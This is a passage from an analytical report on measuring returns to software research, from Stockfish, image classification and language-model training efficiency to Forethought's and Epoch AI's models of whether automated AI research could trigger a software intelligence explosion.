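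SAT solving is the only field whose interval excludes 1, but nobody measured its speed-up directly. If the doubling time is 4.6 years rather than two, the naive estimate falls from 4.17 to 1.8. That is close to the naive estimates for image classification and reinforcement learning, whose intervals both include 1. Unless a direct measurement confirmed the two-year doubling time, the interval for SAT solving would probably include 1 as well.

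Epoch AI's own summary of the study says that none of the four medians is significantly above 1. This conflicts with the published interval for SAT solving, but it is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

### The chess program Stockfish

Stockfish has the detailed record that the other fields lack. Its developers regularly measure how much stronger each new version is, in Elo points. They have also worked out how much strength a program gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to convert the Elo gains into 255 data points on efficiency, where about 99 Elo points correspond to a doubling.

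The Stockfish estimate measures research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform that checks whether proposed changes make Stockfish stronger. A major contributor to the project had recommended this measure. Because it counts experiments rather than people, the result is not strictly comparable with estimates that count authors.

Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the naive estimate of r is 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the Jones law to the whole series by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They allowed for sudden jumps, such as the introduction of neural-network methods in 2020. This gave β = 0.48, λ = 0.39 and r = 0.83 (standard error of r 0.15). The estimate of r is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so r could also be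 above 1.

The naive estimate is almost three times as high because it assumes that the field is already growing at its long-run rate. If the number of researchers stays constant, for example, the Jones law still produces progress, though more and more slowly. The naive method divides the rate of progress by the growth rate of research input, which is zero in this case, so its estimate of r is infinite whatever the true value.

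The error can also be large when research input grows slowly. Suppose β and λ are both 1, so the true r is 1. Efficiency initially grows by 35% a year, and research input grows by 8% a year. After 21 years, efficiency has risen 20-fold, an average growth rate of 14% a year. The naive estimate is 14/8, or about 1.8. Fast progress in the early years raised the average above the long-run growth rate, which would be 8% a year.

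Stockfish seems to have been in a similar position. Under the fitted values, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, far below the 55% its developers achieved.

The data for the four fields do not show whether progress was steady or started fast and then slowed. The Bayesian method allows for both, but with one observation it relies on the prior, which favours steady growth. This helps explain why the medians for image classification and reinforcement learning are so close to the naive estimates. If the naive method overstated r by as much as it did for Stockfish, r would be about 0.5 or 0.6 in every field except SAT solving, where it would be 1.4. There is no particular reason to expect the same error in every field, but an error of that size is clearly possible.

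More detailed histories could settle some of this. Linear programming already has speed measurements for several periods, and researchers could get the same for SAT by running archived solvers. Fitting the Jones law to several periods would still leave wide intervals, but it would give some evidence of how progress varied over time as well as its total.

Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate than to those for the four fields because the Stockfish data are better, and sees it as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by other researchers, uses a higher default return to software research of 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues' results for computer vision and chess. This default lies between those two estimates, but it is above the threshold, while the Stockfish estimate is below it.

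Stockfish is only one program, and its developers may also have learned from other chess programs, whose experiments do not appear in the Fishtest count. The evidence that more testing sped up progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but fairly weak. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest, it did only slightly better than a version in which testing had no effect.

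### What counts as research input

Erdil and colleagues regard the choice of input as one of the main difficulties, and say their results for the four fields are useful only if the author counts are good measures of research input. Economists have the same problem with other technologies. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because the research behind it included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add it all up.

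Ideas also spread between fields. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give the example of residual connections, which vision researchers popularized and which later became standard in language models. Counting only language researchers omits the work behind this idea, but adding all vision researchers would include a great deal of work that never helped language models. The resulting error in r can go in either direction, depending on whether the missing effort grew faster or slower than the counted effort.

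Ho and Whitfill also repeated the estimate for computer vision using the number of papers instead of the number of authors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their result as 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. This is close to the original 1.44, but the agreement is not independent evidence, because both studies use papers from the same OpenAlex categories and so would both include the vision researchers who switched to deep learning.

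Neither count includes computing equipment. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) found in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that deep learning research depends on such equipment much more heavily than most other research.

Progress can also attract researchers as well as result from their work, a problem economists call endogeneity. After AlexNet's success in 2012, many people had good reason to move into deep learning. The number of authors then partly reflects how promising the field looked, so the estimated effect of research can be too high or too low. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes research effort but has no other influence on progress, such as a grant programme whose budget depends on unrelated politics. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish but did not find a convincing one.

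The estimate of r also depends on the prior, especially the assumed initial pace of progress. If efficiency grows much more slowly than the prior implies, the model tends to fit the slow growth as diminishing returns, which lowers r. One observation per field is too few to test whether the Jones law fits.

Erdil and colleagues accept these limitations and call their conclusions tentative, but they argue that the Bayesian estimates are still better than naive ones, which depend on the same assumptions and have further problems. Epoch AI likewise calls the approach far from perfect but preferable to earlier ones. This is a good argument for the method, which at least gives a range, but a weaker one for relying on the numbers. For image classification, the Bayesian and naive estimates differ by only 0.01, and both depend on the same doubling time and the same count of authors.

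*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the work by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed study of returns to software research so far. It describes the evidence as inconclusive but recommends preparing for the possibility that r is high enough for hyperbolic growth.

### Comparison with the whole economy

Returns to research seem to be much lower in the economy as a whole. The usual measure of research output is total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate for the United States corresponds to an r of about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to the same data and got about 0.25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 in its projections, which gives 0.31.

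With an r of 0.32, doubling productivity takes about 9 times as much research effort, and with an r of 0.25 it takes 16 times as much. It takes 2.3 times as much for Stockfish and 1.6 times as much for image classification. Epoch AI concludes that returns are high in software compared with other research.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of popular, narrow targets such as Stockfish and ImageNet, since national productivity also covers many industries that hardly improve. Moore's law is also a narrow target, and its r of about 5 is higher than in any of the four fields. It would be fairer to compare software with a wide range of individual technologies.

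Growth in the wider economy could accelerate even if r is low, because the threshold of 1 applies when the amount of hardware is fixed. Erdil and colleagues describe a simple economy that can invest its output in more machines, which then do the research. If doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^α, growth accelerates whenever r + α is above 1. With r at 0.25, α would have to be above 0.75. Epoch AI therefore thinks growth would probably accelerate if AI systems could do research and companies kept adding computing power.

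The estimates for the US economy are uncertain, even though they draw on 67 years of data. Bloom and colleagues calculated research input by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, whose average training changed a great deal between 1948 and 2014. This measure and productivity both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. When two series move together so closely, it is hard to tell how one affects the other. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 observations are worth only about three independent ones for estimating β and λ separately.

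They could not even rule out that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Most economists would find that hard to believe, but their reasons would have to come from outside this dataset. The four software fields have only one observation each, which is too few to test the effect of research input.

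## Training efficiency in language models compared with the four fields

By the most similar measure, language models improved at almost the same pace as image classifiers. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given quality halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, compared with nine months for image classification. Most estimates for later models are higher, ranging from about 3 to 60 times less compute each year. They vary so widely mainly because researchers measured different things.

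### The first estimate, for 2012 to 2023

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Ho and colleagues collected models' losses on three standard text datasets. Most of the losses came from published papers, and the team tested 25 models itself. Of more than 400 models, 231 had a known date, size and amount of training data.

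They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and co-authors published in 2022 and made two of its terms shrink every year:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a × years) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × years)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b measure how much methods improve each year in their use of model size and data.

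In Hoffmann's original fit, E is 1.69, A is 406.4, α is 0.34, B is 410.7 and β is 0.28. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens then has a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. A method that uses data twice as efficiently lowers the last term to 0.44, as training on 40 billion tokens would.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. Their preferred version gave the halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. Epoch AI reports that updated data widened the preferred version's interval to efficiency gains of 1.5 to 64 times a year, equivalent to halving times from about 20 months down to two.

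The agreement with the vision figure is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both studies and used the same kind of equation, so in both estimates it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of the larger budgets of the same years.

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated their trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000 times. They advise caution about this figure because they saw no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

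### Catching up with old models and improving the best ones

MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the most capable models if compute grew at a given rate. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how old methods would have performed with far more compute, which usually nobody has tested.

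Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers can train on the first model's outputs and know the goal is achievable. The first model may also have been trained inefficiently. But frontier progress could be faster if extra compute improves old methods very little at the highest capability levels.

MIRI measured catch-up from 2023 to 2025, scoring capability with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of 12 scores, MIRI fitted a line to estimate how fast the lowest training compute needed to reach that score fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights was a factor of 57.

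The rates for individual lines ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The steepest line began with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, by Epoch AI's estimates, so this line has the same problem as the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5. Removing Grok 3 and another very large model lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. MIRI's overall judgement is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One commenter called the method unreliable but forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year at one capability level.

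*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concentrates on the most capable models. It combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models, and then uses the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the methods and data. The value of k comes from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. If k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

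Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The first two give annual factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, for reasons that remain unclear. The full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the models that used compute most efficiently, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows that one dataset can support several rates of progress. The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and uses their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The regression separates the effect of compute from progress shared by all developers and from lasting differences between companies.

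Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of the three periods studied. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the annual factor is about 3.5. But the compute used by the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% had fallen by a factor of 50 by the end. Including small developers raises that factor to almost 8,000. If each decline took 26 months, the annual factors would be about 6 and 63.

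| Estimate | What it measures | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Average trend in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5 | Not stated |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Catch-up, major developers only | 6 | Not stated |
| MIRI | Catch-up, median of fitted lines | 16 | Not stated |
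| MIRI | Catch-up, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, weighted average | 57 | Not stated |
| Mertens and colleagues | Catch-up, all developers | 63 | Not stated |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The range reflects different quantities rather than uncertainty about one. The low end describes average pre-training progress up to 2023, and the high end describes how little compute the most efficient developer could later use to match an existing model.

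### Distillation, data and post-training

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models because their measured compute usually leaves out the teacher model's compute. However, developers often do not disclose which of their models are distilled. MIRI includes distilled models because a developer who wants to catch up can normally use existing models. Including them is reasonable for predicting how capabilities spread, but it is little help in estimating how fast the best models could improve.

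Epoch AI thinks better training data may account for most of the measured progress, because developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. At ten times a year, training efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by the differences in their design. Ho and colleagues cannot separate better data from better use of data, so their 8.4-month estimate covers both.

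Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a model that reasons at length. Ho and colleagues leave it out. The newer estimates include some of its benefits, because they use scores from finished models, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. MIRI thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training in the vast majority of these models, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

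Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency in language models, allowing for post-training, improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is an informal judgement that Epoch AI says could change from day to day.

The estimates also cover different years, and progress may have sped up over time. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of this up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the capabilities of the best models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, but compute also contributed to that growth.

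### Which innovations account for the gains

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They used ablation, which means replacing one component of a modern model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. Their test model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the network design that has dominated language modelling since 2017.

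| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 times |

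The savings did not multiply, much as Jordan found on CIFAR-10. Gundlach and colleagues expected the model to need 3.55 times as much compute when they reverted four components at once. It needed 1.33 times as much according to their fitted curves, or 2.7 times according to individual training runs. An older component may work worse among modern parts than in its original design, so testing components one at a time can exaggerate the value of their replacements.

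They also found that the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3. An LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Published estimates for three improvements they did not test give a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, far short of 22,000.

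Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each design after subtracting a loss of 1.9 that no model can avoid. The remaining loss fell in proportion to compute^(−0.093) for the transformer and compute^(−0.067) for the LSTM. When the transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must therefore increase about 24-fold to match it (10^(0.093/0.067)), so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4 without any change to either design.

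A change in how developers divided their compute had a similar effect. In 2020 Kaplan and co-authors recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and co-authors found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. With 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla scaling gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Chinchilla scaling can match the loss of the Kaplan model with 3.7 times less compute. With 10^23 operations, the reduction is about 7-fold. These figures assume that developers followed the two rules, which is uncertain for many models.

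Gundlach and colleagues estimate gains in training efficiency at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 to everything else they included. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year since 2012. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The annual factor is fairly close to the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues found, although the totals differ greatly.

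As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation to the scale in question covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total to 485 or 35,860, which corresponds to annual factors of 1.8 and 2.6. An earlier version of the analysis, which Tadepalli cites, had a total of 6,930. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers.

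### Rates measured on small or old models

If a new method's advantage grows with scale, the rate of progress depends on which old method researchers compare it with. Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with larger budgets each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of 2, so that comparison would show no progress.

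The rate also depends on the size of the training run. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms gave a total gain of only about 20 times. Moore's law would give 32 times in ten years, so a small laboratory would have gained more from better chips.

The same problem could affect the vision estimates. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain is for matching the accuracy of AlexNet, which took only about 3 × 10^17 operations to train, so the gain for today's largest classifiers could be much bigger. They found a similar halving time for matching ResNet-50's accuracy, but training ResNet-50 in full takes only about five times as much compute as training AlexNet. Even the gap between LSTMs and transformers would change by less than a factor of two over that range, so the second test could easily have missed a similar effect of scale.

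Erdil and Besiroglu included much larger networks, but their equation assumes that extra compute is equally valuable for old and new methods. If vision transformers gain more from extra compute than older networks do, the equation would count some of the benefit of larger budgets as yearly algorithmic progress. The nine-month halving time would then depend partly on budgets continuing to grow. Nobody seems to have tested this by training old and new vision networks across a wide range of scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for language models.

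### How far the comparison with the four fields goes

In both pre-training and image classification, many teams worked on popular public benchmarks for about a decade, had strong reasons to find better methods, and reported enough for outsiders to estimate training compute. Comparing 8.4 months with nine is therefore fair, although each interval is wide enough that the true values could differ greatly.

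Comparing MIRI's 16 or 57 times a year with that nine-month figure, which is a factor of 2.5 a year, would be less fair. The vision measurement closest to catch-up is Hernandez and Brown's retraining of networks to AlexNet's accuracy, at 1.7 times a year. But they trained every network on the same images with nearly the same recipe, so their series doesn't include distillation, better data or post-training, all of which could have sped up catch-up in language models.

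Language models can also use less computation in training by using more when they answer. MIRI compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model that the same company released about seven and a half months later. The newer model performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, an annual factor of about 40. But it took more computation to use because it wrote much longer answers. Atari agents similarly needed fewer samples when they did more computation on each one. SAT and linear programming solvers have no separate training stage, so their running times cover the whole calculation.

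Prices provide a partial check. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms made open models with a given score on a science benchmark 3.22 times cheaper to run each year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. This is close to the pre-training rate, but it is based on few models over a short period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares a similar price estimate with the eight-month figure and a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and notes that they agree well. The agreement between the price estimate and the eight-month figure could be a coincidence, because the first measures the cost of running a model and the second measures the compute needed to train one.

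Language model developers have also changed their goals, from predicting text to answering exam questions and then to carrying out tasks with software tools, whereas computer vision researchers could use ImageNet accuracy for a decade. MIRI acknowledges that the Artificial Analysis index probably favours recent models, because few developers trained for tool use two years earlier. Old models may therefore look worse than they were at the tasks their developers cared about.

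Secrecy makes progress harder to measure in language models than in any of the four fields. Commercial linear programming solvers are secret as well, but anyone with a licence can time them, whereas users of a language model cannot tell how much compute its training took. MIRI had to leave out models such as OpenAI's o1 for this reason. Methods also differ between companies. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even models from the same company varied in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, so a trend fitted to models with public compute figures may depend heavily on who chose to publish.

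## What the estimates can say about automated AI research

The returns to research effort in the four fields are now some of the main evidence on whether automated AI research would lead to a software intelligence explosion. Forethought, a research non-profit, starts from the image classification estimate of 1.4 and concludes that software progress would probably accelerate after full automation. That conclusion depends on several large adjustments, especially how one treats the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Counting this computing power lowers the vision estimate to about 0.6 under plausible assumptions.

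### Forethought's two reports

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects the median estimates of r that Erdil and colleagues obtained for chess and the four fields. These range from 0.8 to 3.5, and Forethought considers image classification the most relevant to advanced AI. Forethought also gives a rough r of 4 for algorithms in general, dividing Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. But the 28% applies only to problems of size one billion. The same survey's medians would give an r of about 2 at size one million and 0.9 at size 1,000.

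Forethought then argues that these figures understate r for AI software. Combining better training methods with post-training and techniques that make models run faster might double r. New capabilities might double it again, because a more capable AI researcher is worth more than one that is merely cheaper to run. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4. Holding hardware fixed lowers the guess to about 0.5 to 2, a range centred on the threshold of 1.

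Progress could be fast for a while even below the threshold. If software's first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) narrows the guess to a median of 1.2 in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r |
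|---|---|---|
| Starting point: image classification | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models further | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The next two changes are based on judgement. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio between the two halving times for image classification, nine and 16 months. Forethought attributes the gap to the fixed accuracy target in the slower estimate, which leaves out gains from methods that work only at larger scales. But the target probably explains little of the gap, so the ratio is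 weak evidence of how much fixed hardware would slow progress.

Forethought's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three below and above the median, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives r a 58% chance of being above 1. The reported chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate therefore follows from the chosen median and width.

### What follows in the model

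Forethought's model begins when an AI company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, and the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles, and its median is 0.3. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. The model also lowers r steadily until it reaches zero at the limits of software, so an r of 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance.

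The initial jump in speed matters at least as much. Forethought assumes that automation at first raises the rate of software progress to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 level, with a median of 8. It bases this assumption on small surveys of AI researchers and simple economic reasoning, not on data from the four fields.

Forethought measures the results in years of recent AI progress, half of which it attributes to software. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to advance six times as fast as before. The last column below shows the probability of reaching each result if software simply kept its initial speed and never came near a limit:

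| Result | Full model | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The two headline results, both for a single year, would hardly change if r were exactly 1, because simulations with high and low returns roughly cancel out. The estimates of r matter much more for the extreme outcomes, which require progress to keep accelerating.

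Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. A version with gradual automation gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year, instead of 18%. This version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement because it begins before AI systems have found the easier ideas.

Epoch AI, whose researchers helped produce the original estimates, interprets them more cautiously. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, software progress might slow once hardware stopped improving. Epoch AI concludes that the data are consistent with a software intelligence explosion but are not strong evidence for one. Forethought accepts that fixed hardware would lower r, so the two mostly disagree about the size of the adjustments.

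### From benchmarks to AI researchers

Methods that reduce training compute don't reduce the compute needed to run automated AI researchers by the same factor. Under Chinchilla scaling, a method that cuts training compute to a quarter may do so with half the parameters and half the data. The compute needed to run the model depends on its parameters, so it falls only by half. Forethought therefore also gives an estimate based only on the compute needed to run models. It lowers 1.4 to about 1, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and lower numerical precision.

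For image classifiers this reduction may be unnecessary, since Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to run them fell about as fast as the computation needed to train them. The reinforcement learning estimate does not show how many more automated researchers a fixed number of chips could run, because agents often used extra computation to learn from fewer samples. Solver speed is closer to the quantity required for the model, but each solver does only one kind of calculation.

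Counts of human authors are also a poor match for AI labour. New researchers bring different training and ideas, while copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more often. On the other hand, AI researchers could become faster and more capable, which author counts would not capture. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a follow-up by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the first report, cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

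The Jones law also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. If research effort suddenly became enormous, the equation would predict almost immediate progress, even though some experiments take weeks and some have to wait for the results of others. Researchers fitted the law to fields in which effort grew over years, but automation could multiply effort much faster.

Returns may also fall as software approaches its limits. Forethought estimates that training efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after automation. This assumes that human learning is 100 to a million times as efficient as training the first automated researchers, and that a further 10,000- to 10-billion-fold improvement is possible. Even the low end, a millionfold gain, is far more than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for language models between 2014 and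 2023.

The model's steady decline in r is also a guess, and Forethought says it could be wrong in either direction. Progress can slow even when no known limit is near, as it did in linear programming after the early 2000s.

Doing well on a fixed benchmark also takes a much narrower set of skills than doing research. Vision researchers knew what score they wanted and could measure it quickly. AI researchers also have to choose questions, interpret unclear results and decide which ideas deserve a large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems optimise measurable parts of AI development, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. Feedback could speed up narrow capabilities without doing the same for broad ones. It could even stall within AI research if systems became excellent at optimising code but no better at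 finding new approaches.

### Counting the compute used for experiments

The strongest objection to the estimates is that they leave out the computing power researchers need to test ideas, which grew greatly each year. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in the number of authors attributes all the progress to people, including the part that came from running more experiments. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, has to continue without growth in hardware.

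A simple way to count both inputs is the Cobb-Douglas form:

research input = C^p × L^(1 − p)

C is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and p is the compute share (a different p from the one in Forethought's formula). With p = 0.4, 1% more compute raises research input as much as 0.67% more research labour. In a field that grows steadily, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

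For image classification, efficiency grew by 0.924 a year and the number of authors by 0.637, both as continuous rates. Suppose that compute for experiments quadrupled every year, a rate of ln 4 or 1.386, and that the compute share was 0.4. Then:

growth of research input = 0.4 × 1.386 + 0.6 × 0.637 = 0.937

λ/β = 0.924/0.937 = 0.99

If AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, only labour grows, and its exponent is 0.6. The value to compare with 1 is therefore 0.6 × 0.99, or 0.59, whereas the naive estimate was 1.45.

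Both compute figures are assumptions. They are plausible for leading AI companies, but nobody measured them for vision research. The calculation also assumes steady growth, the Cobb-Douglas form and an accurate count of authors. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| Growth of experimental compute | Compute share | λ/β | Value with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.45 |
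| Doubles each year | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Quadruples each year | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| Quadruples each year | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Quadruples each year | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The first row matches the naive estimate, so that estimate is correct only if experimental compute did not grow. If the compute share is 0.4, the result falls below 1 when experimental compute grows by more than about 54% a year.

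Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. This was also true in the past, so a consistent calculation has to count the effect in both periods. If the number of experiments grows with both hardware and efficiency, past research input grew by 0.4 × (1.386 + 0.924) + 0.6 × 0.637, or 1.31 a year, and λ/β is 0.71. With automated research, labour and experiments would both grow in proportion to efficiency, so 0.71 is the value to compare with 1. The efficiency gains therefore make up for only part of the missing hardware growth.

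Ho and Whitfill made a similar calculation for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. They used growth rates of about 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute spending and 0.85 for staff, with a compute share of 0.67. This gives a λ/β of about 0.96, or 0.32 with compute fixed. The inputs are again uncertain. If efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, compute fourfold and staff 1.6-fold, and the compute share was 0.4, the value with compute fixed would be 0.9. It would be 1.8 if doubled to account for capability gains, as Forethought does.

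Forethought's own median is just as sensitive. Forethought reduces r by a quarter because experimental compute stops growing, while the main vision calculation implies a reduction of about 59%. With the larger reduction and every other step unchanged, the median falls from 1.2 to about 0.6. With the same threefold margins, the chance that r is above 1 falls from about 60% to 30%. But the factor of 9/16 also corrects for fixed hardware, so some of this reduction may count the same effect twice. Without that factor, the median would be about 1.1.

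### Can more researchers replace compute?

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Economists use a more general equation, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), to relax this assumption:

Y = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, and C, L and Y all equal 1 at the start. The number ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas form. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and the pace has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break:

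| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit |

An often-cited estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, close to the value in the second row. If AI research were similar, progress without more compute could never exceed about six times today's rate. But AI research may have little in common with manufacturing.

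Whitfill and Wu, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, together covering 2014 to 2024. They inferred the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to salaries and companies respond by buying much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

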